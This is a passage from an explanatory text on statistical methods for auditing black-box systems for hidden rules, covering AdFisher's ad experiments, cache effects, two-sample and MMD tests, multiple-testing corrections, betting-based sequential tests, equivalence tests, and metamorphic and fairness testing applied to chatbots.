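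With language models, the shared resource can be a cache. Many servers store intermediate results for text they have processed and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on open-source serving software with 80 multi-step tasks, at temperature zero and one request at a time. Repeated runs matched in every token with reuse off, but with reuse on, one model (Qwen2.5-7B) took a different course in 37% of the tasks, and in 82.5% when its weights were compressed from 16 bits to four. When the researchers restored the state of the cache before each run, the cached runs also repeated exactly, but they still differed from the uncached runs.

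A tester who always sends the plain prompt first and the suspect one second may therefore compare an uncached calculation with a cached one every time, which could produce the same difference on every run. Randomising the order spreads the cache hits over both groups. The study found no detectable net change in accuracy on school maths problems, so caching is more likely to mislead tests that compare exact wording than tests that compare average scores. Commercial operators' caches may behave differently from those in the study.

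### AdFisher's gender experiment

Datta and colleagues built a program called AdFisher to run experiments of this design on Google's ads. In May 2014, it started 100 blocks of ten Firefox browsers, all without cookies or browsing history. In each block, it set the gender of five randomly chosen browsers to female and the other five to male on Google's Ad Settings page, where users could see and edit what Google had inferred about them. All ten then visited the same 100 employment websites, waited until every browser in the block had finished, and collected ads from the *Times of India* website. They ran on one machine with the same internet address.

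To measure the difference between the two groups' ads, AdFisher then trained a classifier, a program that predicts a browser's group from the ads it received. Counting ads that contain a particular word instead would have required a good guess about where the difference lay. The classifier counted how often a browser received each ad, multiplied each count by a weight, and added up the results. A positive sum meant one gender and a negative sum the other. During training, AdFisher chose weights that worked well on the first 90 blocks, or 900 browsers.

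AdFisher tested the classifier on the remaining 100 browsers, in the last ten blocks. With more than 500 different ads, a classifier can easily find coincidences that separate the browsers in its training data, but those coincidences do not carry over to new browsers. If gender had no effect, the classifier should have been right about half the time on the test browsers, but it was right 93% of the time.

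AdFisher used the classifier's accuracy as the test statistic. It reshuffled the labels within the test blocks a million times and counted how often the classifier's predictions matched the shuffled labels at least as well as they matched the real ones. The reported p-value, 0.0000053, is a cautious upper bound, the value that results when no reshuffle does as well. After correction for the study's five gender experiments, it was 0.0000265.

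High accuracy shows that the groups' ads differ, and the classifier's weights show how. The two ads that most strongly predicted a male browser came from a career coaching service and promoted executive jobs paying more than $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The more common of the two reached 402 of the 500 male browsers and 60 of the 500 female ones. Guessing "male" for every browser that had seen that ad and "female" otherwise would be right 84% of the time, so the classifier probably used other ads too.

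### What the failed repeats mean

In July 2014, Datta and colleagues ran three more gender experiments with employment sites. One repeated the May design, another collected ads from the *Guardian* instead, and the last had the browsers visit ten popular websites as well. The classifiers were right 55%, 57% and 56% of the time, and none of these results was significant (p-values between 0.12 and 0.20).

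These results are weak evidence that the effect had disappeared. In another experiment of the same size, an accuracy of 59% gave a p-value of 0.053, so a classifier needed roughly 60% to reach significance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 57% would get 60 or more of 100 test browsers right only about 31% of the time.

The supply of ads had changed, though. In the July run that repeated the May design, showings of the two coaching ads fell from 2,170 to 48, and one of the ads disappeared. All 48 showings went to male browsers, but only 15 browsers saw the remaining ad. A rule that guessed "male" for those 15 and "female" for everyone else would be right 51.5% of the time. Classifier accuracy is useful for finding unexpected differences, but it is a poor measure of an effect that reaches few units.

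A test aimed at the coaching ad would have been much more sensitive. If gender had no effect, the chance that all 15 browsers were in the male group is at most 1 in 32,768. The May experiment had already singled out this ad, so Datta and colleagues could have planned such a test before collecting the July data. Because they did not, the figure is only a hint that the skew persisted in the few remaining showings. They suggested that a longer experiment with more blocks might have reached significance.

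The May result is therefore strong evidence about one advertiser's ads on one website at one time, but it does not establish that Google generally showed men better job ads. In the May experiment without the employment sites, the classifier was right only 48% of the time.

### Stand-ins for personal traits

The gender experiment changed a setting, and its conclusion is about that setting. Many traits have no such setting, so testers use something associated with the trait and risk changing several things at once. Datta and colleagues had half of their browsers visit the 100 leading websites on substance abuse while the other half waited. The classifier was right 81% of the time, again with a corrected p-value below 0.00005. Browsers that had visited the sites received 3,309 ads for a rehabilitation centre called Watershed, and the others received none. (The rows of the paper's table add up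 to 3,409.) The Ad Settings page listed no interests for any browser, so a user who checked it would have found no sign that the visits affected the ads.

This finding held up in July. An exact repeat reached 98% accuracy, a version with another news site reached 62%, and one with extra browsing reached 65%. All three results were significant.

It is less clear what triggered the ads. Watershed's own website was among the 100 sites, and advertisers can pay for remarketing, which shows ads to people who have visited their pages. Datta and colleagues thought remarketing was the likely explanation, so Google may have recorded a visit to one company's site without inferring anything about addiction. The same ambiguity affects their disability experiment, in which two ads for wheelchairs and mobility aids appeared 1,076 times in one group and never in the other. Both ads linked to a site that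 the first group had visited.

Comparing browsers that visit websites with browsers that wait also changes more than the topic, because only one group has a browsing history. Tests with the same design showed no significant difference for sites on infertility, mental disorders or adult content, so browsing alone probably does not explain the rehab ads. A better control group would visit 100 sites on an unrelated subject. To separate the effect of the topic from that of a single advertiser, the tester could also remove Watershed's site from the list and check whether the rehab ads still appear.

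Names cause a similar problem in tests of language models. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked four models what they inferred from the names it used for Black and White applicants. All four identified the intended race every time, but some also inferred social status. One model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status and another rated none that way, while human raters did so for 56%. No model rated a White-coded name as lower status. A model that treats the two sets of names differently may therefore be reacting to race, to class, or to how common the names are. Such a difference shows that the name matters, but separating race from class would require names that differ in race and match in perceived status.

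Other stand-ins for a user's race may give different results from names. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a first name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and measured how each signal changed the answers compared with requests that lacked it. Black and White versions of the same kind of signal changed the answers in almost the same way (a correlation of about 0.98), but the changes from different signals for the same race were less similar (about 0.66). GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users under some signals and White users under others, so an auditor who used only one signal could have reported a bias in either direction. The results differed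 partly because a signal such as dialect changes the wording of the whole prompt.

One remedy is to hold everything about a simulated user fixed except the attribute being tested. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) separates its simulated users' attributes from their behaviour, which a language model controls according to a fixed policy. It then treats each persona as a block and compares results within it, so oddities in the behaviour should cancel out.

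### Google or the advertisers

AdFisher could establish that the gender setting changed the ads, but not who was responsible, because it treated Google, the advertisers, the websites and their other users as a single black box. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018) later set out the possibilities in *Discrimination in Online Advertising*. Google could have programmed the difference. The coaching company could have targeted men, or rival advertisers could have outbid it to reach women. Google's system could also have learned from real users that men were more likely to click on the ad.

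The company denied targeting by gender and said that it sought experienced executives over 45 with high pay. Those criteria could favour men among real users, but the simulated users behaved identically and differed only in the gender setting, so differences in apparent age or wealth cannot explain the result. Google could still have learned from real people that high earners are more often men, and applied that pattern to the gender setting. According to *Discrimination and Opacity in Online Behavioral Advertising*, the researchers' project page, Google told one journalist that advertisers generally target women more, which would fit the explanation about rival bids. It told another that advertisers can choose their audience.

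Auditors can narrow down the cause if they control more of the inputs. For *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann bought pairs of ads for similar jobs and ran them at the same time for the same audience. One pair advertised delivery driver jobs at the pizza chain Domino's and the grocery service Instacart. The jobs require similar qualifications, but pizza delivery drivers are mostly men and grocery delivery workers are mostly women.

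The auditors chose the targeting, so no other advertiser's preferences could explain a difference between the two ads. Because the ads ran at the same time, both faced the same competition and the same mix of men and women online. Imana and colleagues found a significant gender skew on Facebook but none on LinkedIn. They attributed the skew to Facebook's delivery algorithm but could not say what in the algorithm produced it.

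### The same design for language models

Suppose a tester suspects that the word "loan" makes a chatbot refuse more often. She prepares ten blocks of ten calls each, with the word in five calls per block, and shuffles the order within each block. She sends each block within a few minutes and spreads the blocks over a week, the period Tschisgale and Wulff recommend covering. If the word raises refusals from 20% to 60%, a test on these 100 calls at the 5% threshold will detect the increase about 99% of the time.

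The tester starts a new conversation for every call, with the account's memory and web search switched off. She sends the same model version, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message), temperature and length limit each time. Leaving a setting at its default is risky because the operator can change the default during the test. She also records the time, the position in the sequence and the model name the service returns. If a call fails, she repeats it within its block, following a rule set in advance, because dropping failed calls could remove more from one group than from the other.

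Fresh sessions make the comparison fair, but they can miss rules that depend on a user's history. Tschantz and colleagues had two browsers visit websites popular with women or with men, and Google took about 30 hours to list a gender for either browser. A test that ran each new browser for ten minutes would have ended before then.

Memory can have large effects in chatbots too. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people put the same prompts to ChatGPT or Gemini through their own accounts. They also sent the prompts, without any history, to the underlying models through the operators' programming interfaces. When asked to recommend companies, the model without history named Tesla 93% of the time, while users' own chatbots named it 35% of the time. This comparison changes more than the history, because a consumer app may add instructions and use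 settings that the programming interface does not. Wang and colleagues came closer to isolating memory by adding past conversations or user profiles to prompts sent through the programming interface. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, every simulated user's score on a knowledge test was lower than any score the model got without a history.

A tester who suspects that a rule depends on an account's history can make that history the only input that differs. She creates accounts, randomly assigns half to a series of conversations about debt and half to equally long conversations about gardening, and then sends the same new request from all of them at the same time. She needs many accounts because each one counts as a single observation.

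## Testing whether two sets of outputs differ by more than chance

Once a fair comparison has produced two sets of outputs, a two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would make them differ at least as much as they do. The simplest case is a yes/no outcome. Suppose a chatbot refuses 12 of 100 requests that contain a suspect word and 4 of 100 that don't.

The pooled z-test compares this difference with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. If the word has no effect, both groups have the same refusal rate, best estimated as 16 in 200, or 8%. The standard error is then √(0.08 × 0.92 × 2/100), or 3.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 8 points is 2.09 standard errors, and a normal distribution produces a value at least that far from zero about 4% of the time.

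Fisher's exact test applies the tea-tasting calculation to the same data. The tester takes the 16 refusals as given and calculates how often randomly labeling the 200 replies would put at least 12 of them in either group. This would happen 6.5% of the time, so the result is not significant at the 5% threshold under Fisher's test, although it is under the other test.

Fisher's test and the z-test disagree because refusals come in whole numbers. A random labeling splits 16 refusals exactly 12 to 4, in either direction, 4.9% of the time, and more unevenly 1.6% of the time. The exact p-value therefore jumps from 1.6% for a 13 to 3 split to 6.5% for a 12 to 4 split. At a 5% threshold, a split must be at least 13 to 3 to count as significant under Fisher's test, so the test's false-alarm rate is only 1.6%. The z-test replaces these steps with a smooth curve and counts a 12 to 4 split as significant,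 which raises its false-alarm rate to 6.5%, slightly above the threshold. A common compromise, the mid-p value, counts only half of the 4.9% chance of an exact 12 to 4 split and gives 4.1%.

The two p-values, 4% and 7%, are essentially the same moderate evidence. The tester should choose one test before collecting data, because running both and reporting the smaller p-value produces extra false alarms. Fisher's test is the safer choice before a public accusation, since its false-alarm rate never exceeds the threshold. A confidence interval is more informative than either p-value. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 15.4 percentage points, so the word might cause hardly any refusals or many.

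### How many calls a test needs

Let the true refusal rates be p₁ and p₂, with n calls in each group. The standard error of the observed difference is the square root of [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n. A two-sided test at the 5% threshold requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around the true one, so for an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in total. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives:

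n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 4% and 12%, this is 7.85 × 0.144/0.0064, or 177 calls per group. The z-test computes its threshold from the pooled rate of 8%, which raises the number to 180. Fisher's test needs about 205. With 100 calls per group, the z-test has roughly 55% power, so a tester who repeats the experiment above at the same size may well get a non-significant result even if the rule is real.

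Detecting smaller effects takes many more calls, about 550 per group for a rise from 4% to 8%. The formula also requires the calls to be independent, so if the suspected trigger is an attribute of the account, n is the number of accounts, not calls.

### Comparing the meaning of free text

Refusal counts ignore everything else in a reply. A hidden rule might make a chatbot recommend a different treatment or a more expensive product without refusing anything. Rauba and colleagues developed distribution-based perturbation analysis for such cases. It has four steps:

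1. The tester collects k replies to the original prompt and k replies to the changed one.
2. An embedding model converts each reply into a long list of numbers, chosen so that replies with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester scores the similarity of two replies by the cosine of the angle between their lists. One set of scores, P₀, compares the original replies with one another. The other, P₁, compares each original reply with each reply to the changed prompt. With 20 replies per prompt, P₀ has 190 scores and P₁ has 400.
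3. The tester measures how far apart the two sets of scores are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ½KL(P₀‖M) + ½KL(P₁‖M), where M is the average of the two distributions and KL(P‖M) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over all values of the score. It is zero when the distributions are identical. This number is the effect size.
4. The tester runs a permutation test, reshuffling the 2k replies between the two groups and recomputing the effect size each time.

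The last step shuffles the replies, not the scores. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024) described an earlier version of the method that permuted the similarity scores. One odd reply among 20 affects 19 scores in P₀ and 20 in P₁, so the 590 scores are not 590 independent observations. Treating them as independent is the same mistake as counting ads when the experiment assigned browsers.

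Rauba and colleagues tested the method on nine models, using a medical question. They compared each model's replies to the question with and without an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of it. Four of the roles were medical and four were not (comedian, robot from the future, reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, and child). They expected only the non-medical roles to change the replies.

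GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 fitted this expectation fairly well. Together they had significant changes in none of the eight tests of medical roles and five of the eight tests of other roles. The seven smaller models had significant changes in 7 of 28 medical tests and 6 of 28 others. Rauba and colleagues concluded that smaller models are less robust, but these models differed from one another. Llama-3.1-8B had the expected pattern, with three significant changes, all for non-medical roles, while two other models had no significant changes.

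Of the 72 tests, 18 were significant at the 5% level. If no role had any effect, we would still expect 3 or 4 significant results on average. Eighteen is far more than that, so at least some roles changed the replies, but the p-values don't show which of the 18 results are false alarms.

The results also depend on the embedding model. Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona test with four embedding models. Three of the eight roles produced significant changes with the model used in most of their experiments, but all eight did with each of the other three. The number of significant roles also ranged from two to eight depending on the distance measure. A tester using the same method could therefore report either no significant effect or a highly significant one for "Act as a doctor". Prompt length matters too. None of the 16 tests with prompts of 800 or 900 tokens was significant, so a test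 that works on short prompts may miss the same instruction in a long one.

The method can also miss a real difference because it never compares the replies to the changed prompt with one another. Suppose a chatbot approves half of all loan applications at random, but a hidden rule makes it reject every applicant from one town. Two replies to ordinary applicants match half the time. A reply to an ordinary applicant and a rejection of someone from the town also match half the time. P₀ and P₁ are therefore the same, although the rule has changed half of the decisions for the town. If 20 replies to ordinary applicants split evenly and all 20 replies to applicants from the town are rejections, the method's p-value is about 0.72. Fisher's exact test on the same replies gives 0.0004.

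### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this problem by using all three comparisons. The tester chooses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outputs are, and computes:

MMD = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

In the loan example, let the kernel be 1 for matching decisions and 0 otherwise. The averages are 0.5 within the first group, 1 within the second and 0.5 between them, so the MMD is 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the two groups had the same output distribution, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero. A permutation test shows whether the MMD measured from a sample is larger than chance would produce.

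In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to check whether an online service runs the model it advertises. They compared the service's replies with those from a trusted copy of the model, and compared replies only with other replies to the same prompt, so differences between prompts did not add noise. The same calculation can also compare two prompts, two accounts or two dates.

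The main decision is which kernel to use. A kernel that scores 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise can in theory detect any difference between two distributions, given enough samples. But two long replies sampled at a temperature of 1 are almost never identical, so with small samples this kernel usually scores every pair 0 and shows no difference. Gao and colleagues got better results with a kernel, related to the Hamming distance, that counts the positions where two replies have the same token.

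This test had a median power of 77.4% at the 5% threshold when comparing models with altered copies of themselves. Some copies had compressed weights, which operators use to save money, and others added a watermark. Each comparison used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts. The model and its copy each gave 10 replies per prompt, of up to 50 tokens each.

That median covers very different cases:

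| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For the 8-bit version of Gemma-2 9B, the test was no more likely to detect the change than to give a false alarm when nothing had changed, so a non-significant result there would be almost no evidence that the model was unchanged. Replacing one model with another was much easier to detect. Even in a harder version of the test that compared characters instead of tokens, power was 100% for every pair of different models except some within the Llama family, where it was about 75%. Because power depends on the change, a tester should measure it on a known change similar to the suspected one.

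### What each test can miss

The Hamming kernel compares outputs one position at a time. Suppose one system answers two questions with "yes, yes" or "no, no", each half the time, and another answers "yes, no" or "no, yes", also each half the time. Both systems say "yes" half the time at each position, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same pair of answers. The kernel is also sensitive to shifts in position. An extra word at the start of a reply moves every later token, which can leave hardly any matches between two otherwise identical replies.

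In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often several tests flag minor changes. They tested five models with each of three added system messages: a single space, the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. They counted every significant difference as a false alarm because the weights stayed the same. The Hamming test produced 10 false alarms in 15 comparisons, including 3 for the single space. A test that ranks each reply by its probability under the trusted model produced 8, and an MMD test on embeddings produced 3.

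One test offers a model several interchangeable tools, such as three calendar programs, and records which it picks. The kernel, which measures how similar two outputs are, scores 1 when two calls pick the same tool for the same task. With 20 tasks and 50 calls per task, the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models, so a coarse measure can still distinguish models if it captures a stable pattern in their behavior.

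Whether the other tests' results were false alarms depends on what the tester wants to detect. They were wrong as evidence of a different model, but a system message is part of the input, so it may have changed the distribution of the text. For a tester looking for hidden instructions, a test that reacts to them may be preferable.

| What the test compares | What it can miss | What else can set it off |
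|---|---|---|
| Refusal counts | Any change in the content of answers | Errors in classifying replies as refusals |
| Embeddings | Changes in wording, and any detail the embedding barely registers, perhaps a drug dose | Harmless changes of topic or tone |
| Tokens by position | Changes in how tokens combine | An extra word or a new format |
| Whole texts, exact match | Most changes, if replies are long and samples small | Any change in wording, if samples are large |
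| Choice of tool | Any change that leaves the choice the same | A prompt that alters the format of tool calls |

AdFisher's classifier is another two-sample test. It learns from the data what to compare, but needs a separate set of units for the final test. For a chatbot, a tester can often write down the suspected effect, such as "recommends the operator's own product", and count the replies that show it. This count usually has more power than a general test if the tester guessed the right effect, but it can miss even a large difference otherwise.

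### Running many tests

A tester who checks 72 suspects at the 5% level has a 97.5% chance (1 − 0.95⁷²) of at least one false alarm if none of the suspects has an effect and the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/72, or about 0.0007. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even when the tests are not independent. At most two of the 18 significant persona results would meet that threshold, because only two had p-values below 0.001.

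The stricter threshold reduces power unless each group gets more calls. In the sample-size formula, 1.96 becomes 3.39, so detecting a difference between rates of 4% and 12% takes about 410 calls per group instead of 180. A threshold 72 times stricter therefore requires only 2.3 times as many calls for each comparison.

Other corrections lose less power. The Holm method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never detects fewer effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. It uses the largest rank i at which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and every result up to that rank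 counts as significant. Its standard guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related.

Suppose six tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.40. Without correction, five are significant at the 0.05 level. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four, Holm two and Bonferroni one. A tester who screens many words and plans to retest the best candidates can use Benjamini–Hochberg, since the retest will remove most false alarms. A tester who plans to accuse an operator from a single result needs Holm or Bonferroni.

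Gao and colleagues tested online services with three sets of prompts and flagged a service if it failed on any of them. To apply the Bonferroni correction, they used a threshold of 0.01/3 for each set. Such corrections only work if the tester counts every test, including unreported ones. Trying four embedding models with each of six distance measures on one pair of prompts makes 24 tests, even if only one appears in the write-up.

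### Stopping early

Checking the p-value during an experiment is also a form of multiple testing. With ten equally spaced checks at the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 19%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that it reaches 100% with unlimited checking. If the tester who got 12 refusals against 4 adds another 100 calls per group because her p-value was 0.07, but would have stopped at 0.04, her final p-value will be too low.

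Some tests let the tester stop at any time. One of these is a series of bets. The tester sends requests in pairs, one with the suspect word and one without, in random order. She starts with one imaginary dollar and, before each pair, bets half her money at even odds that the chatbot will refuse only the request with the word. Her money is multiplied by 1.5 if she is right and by 0.5 if the chatbot refuses only the other request. If it refuses both or neither, her money stays the same.

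If the word has no effect, the two outcomes are equally likely and the average multiplier is 1, so no strategy can be expected to make money. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is then at most 1 in 20, a result known as Ville's inequality. The tester can therefore check her total after every pair and declare the result significant at the 5% level as soon as she has 20 dollars. Eight winning bets in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. Statisticians call the running total an e-process.

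If the word raises refusals from 20% to 60%, the tester wins a bet in 48% of pairs and loses in 8%. Her money typically passes 20 dollars after about 22 pairs. An ordinary test needs 23 calls of each kind for 80% power. The betting test has less power at that sample size, because in many runs she will still have less than 20 dollars after 23 pairs. But if she has 12 dollars at that point, she can continue without invalidating the result.

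Richter, He and colleagues (2024) used betting to compare two versions of a model in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. A separate program scores each reply for a behaviour such as toxicity, and a small neural network trained on the earlier results sets the bets on the next ones. In one experiment, they removed a model's safety training by training it further. Using up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the versions closest to the original, and false alarms stayed below 5%.

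Zhou and colleagues extended the approach to testers who choose each new prompt based on earlier replies. They sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. Their null hypothesis is that the system performs well enough on every group of inputs above a chosen size. Rejecting it shows that the system falls short on at least one such group. A tester who finds no such group can conclude that none exists only if her search strategy would eventually have found one.

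### Significance and effect size

A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the amount of data. With 10,000 calls per group, refusal rates of 21.2% and 20% give a z-test p-value of about 0.04. With 100 calls per group, rates of 12% and 4% give about the same p-value, although the difference is 8 percentage points instead of 1.2. Any report of a hidden rule should therefore state the size of the difference and its confidence interval.

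For free text, the size of a difference is harder to interpret, because an MMD of 0.03 has no obvious meaning. Gao and colleagues measured the distances between known models for comparison. One provider's version of Llama-3 8B was 0.03 away from the original, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

With enough data, a test can also detect differences that don't matter, such as rounding differences between two servers that run the same model on different hardware. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by using two trusted versions of each model, one with full-precision weights and one with 16-bit weights, and flagging a service only if it differed significantly from both. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, pooled results from several acceptable set-ups and flagged only results outside the pooled range. With one model, allowing for the harmless differences between two types of GPU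 made it harder to detect that a provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

Richter and colleagues built a tolerance into the null hypothesis, so their test flags only changes above a set size. In one experiment, they set the tolerance to the distance between a model and the same model with different sampling settings.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A non-significant result does not show that an input makes no difference. Reporting such a result as "no effect" is still one of the most common errors in the scientific literature, according to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026). In the persona experiment, GPT-4's four non-significant medical results do not show that its answers stayed the same.

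An equivalence test checks whether the difference between two sets of outputs is too small to matter. The tester first chooses a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 percentage points. She then tests two null hypotheses, one that the true difference is +5 points or higher and one that it is −5 points or lower. If she can reject both at the 5% level, she can conclude that the difference lies within the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes this procedure, which is called two one-sided tests. It gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level, which leaves 5% in each tail.

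The two kinds of test can produce any combination of results:

| Refusals | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Significant difference (z-test)? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 and 4 of 100 | 1.8 to 14.2 | Yes | No |
| 20 of 100 and 20 of 100 | −9.3 to 9.3 | No | No |
| 240 of 1,200 and 240 of 1,200 | −2.7 to 2.7 | No | Yes |
| 2,120 of 10,000 and 2,000 of 10,000 | 0.3 to 2.1 | Yes | Yes |

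Testers most often misread the second row. The two groups have the same refusal rate, but the data are compatible with a rule that adds 9 refusals per 100 calls. In the last row, the word has a small effect.

Showing that two rates are equivalent takes a lot of data. If both true rates are 20%, a tester needs about 1,100 calls per group for an 80% chance of showing that they are within 5 points of each other, and about 6,900 per group for the same chance of showing that they are within 2 points.

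Researchers need to justify the margin and set it before they see the data, because almost any two systems are equivalent within a wide enough margin. In *NOLLI*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) compared the accuracy of 12 models on matched puzzles in English and Korean. They had set a margin of 10 points, and the differences ranged from 2.7 points in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English, so they concluded that accuracy was equivalent. With a margin of 3 points, they could not have reached that conclusion for every model. *M-GATE* (2026) uses a narrower margin, 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, to test whether models score the same on language tasks at temperature zero as at their default temperature.

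Another option is to report the smallest margin the data support and let readers judge it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for an experiment with more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make even a trivial effect statistically significant. In the second row of the table, that margin is 9.3 points.

Even with a narrow margin, an equivalence test covers only the outcome and the mix of inputs that the tester chose. If a chatbot refuses every request containing a certain word, and that word occurs in one request in 1,000, the rule adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the average refusal rate. Given enough calls, the chatbot would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 1 percentage point, even though it refuses every request containing the word. Richter and colleagues note the same limit in their test, which they did not design to find isolated changes such as backdoors.

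## Choosing changes that should leave the answer the same

A two-sample test can show that changing a request changed the replies, but that is suspicious only if the replies should have stayed the same. For example, a chatbot that suggests different doses for a child and an adult is working properly. To find a hidden rule, a tester needs a change she can defend as irrelevant. Software testers have used such changes since the 1990s because they often don't know what the correct output is.

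*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Testers call any means of doing so an oracle. A tester can check a pocket calculator by doing the sum by hand, but a route planner for a whole country has no oracle, because checking that a route is the shortest means solving the problem again. Chatbots are harder still to check, since nobody can say whether a single salary recommendation is wrong.

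### Metamorphic and differential testing

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking outputs against each other. The tester states a metamorphic relation, a relationship that must hold between the outputs for two related inputs, and looks for pairs that break it. On a map of two-way roads, for example, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A.

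If every road is two-way, swapping the start and end of a trip should leave the shortest distance the same. Suppose that A is 1 km from B, B is 5 km from C, and a direct road of 3 km connects A and C. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program that overwrites a stored distance whenever it examines another route, even a longer one. From A to C, it stores 3 km, examines the route through B and returns 6 km. From C to A, it returns 3 km. On a large map, it would be hard to notice that 6 is wrong, but the mismatch shows that at least one answer is. With one-way streets, the two distances could differ without any fault.

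A relation can also predict that the output should change. In another of their examples, a program correctly finds 25 in sixth place in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. It should then find 18 in fifth place and 40 in seventh, but it reports that neither number is in the list.

Differential testing keeps the input the same and changes the system. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, gave the same randomly generated programs to several C compilers. A compiler whose result differed from the others might have a bug. One rejected the valid expression 1==1==1, and another failed on numbers with too many leading zeros. But two correct compilers can give different results, because the C standard leaves some choices open. Rounding caused differences too, so McKeeman printed only a few significant digits, much as a chatbot tester reduces a long reply to "refused" or "answered".

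Neither method detects a fault that affects both outputs equally. Swapping the gender won't reveal bad advice that a chatbot gives to men and women alike, and comparing chatbots won't reveal a prejudice they all share.

### From equal outputs to equal distributions

Both methods treat any disagreement as a possible fault, which makes sense only if the system always gives the same output for the same input. Chatbot A from the first section refuses 20% of requests at random, so it treats two identical requests differently 32% of the time. A metamorphic test that tries each pair once would report a violation in about a third of pairs, even if the change had no effect. A differential test of two copies of chatbot A would do the same. If the change triggered a rule that raised refusals from 20% to 60%, the share of mismatched pairs would rise only to 56%.

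Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing in 2007 to solve this problem. The tester runs the program many times on each input, then uses a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of outputs have the distributions that the relation predicts. *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues, 2007) gives simulations as an example of software with random output. Suppose a program simulates how long customers wait at a bank counter. Entering the same data in seconds instead of minutes should make the waiting times 60 times as large. No two runs will match, so the tester runs the program 500 times with each unit, divides the times in seconds by 60 and compares the distributions.

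*Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* applies the method to neural networks whose training starts from random weights, without requiring testers to fix the random numbers first. When testers suspect that a chatbot has a hidden rule, the relation they check is usually equality, meaning that the output distribution should be the same whichever name appears in the request. This is probabilistic noninterference with the name as the H input. Differential testing also has a statistical form, which Gao and colleagues used to compare online services with trusted copies of the same models.

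### Themis and causal discrimination

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, applied the same idea to discrimination. Their program, Themis, generates a random loan applicant, runs the decision software, then runs it again with only the applicant's race or gender changed. The causal discrimination score is the share of applicants for whom the change alters the decision. A more common measure, the group score, is the difference between the groups' approval rates.

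The group score can miss discrimination that goes in both directions. Galhotra and colleagues tested a program that other researchers had designed to avoid gender discrimination when predicting incomes. Its group score for gender was 0.52%, but its causal score was 11.27%. If both figures were exact, the program would have favoured one gender in about 5.9% of cases and the other in about 5.4%. But both are estimates, and the study's estimates can be wrong. Another program had a group score of 8.9% and a causal score of 7.2%, although Galhotra and colleagues prove that the true causal score is never lower than the true group score.

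Themis stores one result per applicant and reuses it, which works only if the software is not random. For chatbot A, which ignores every attribute, it would report a causal score of 32% for an attribute with two possible values. The score would rise to 67% for an attribute with five values, because Themis counts an applicant if any of the four alternatives gives a different result. To adapt the method to a chatbot, a tester has to repeat each request and should compare refusal rates separately for each prompt, because a rule that raises refusals for some prompts and lowers them for others can leave the average unchanged.

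### False alarms in tests of language models

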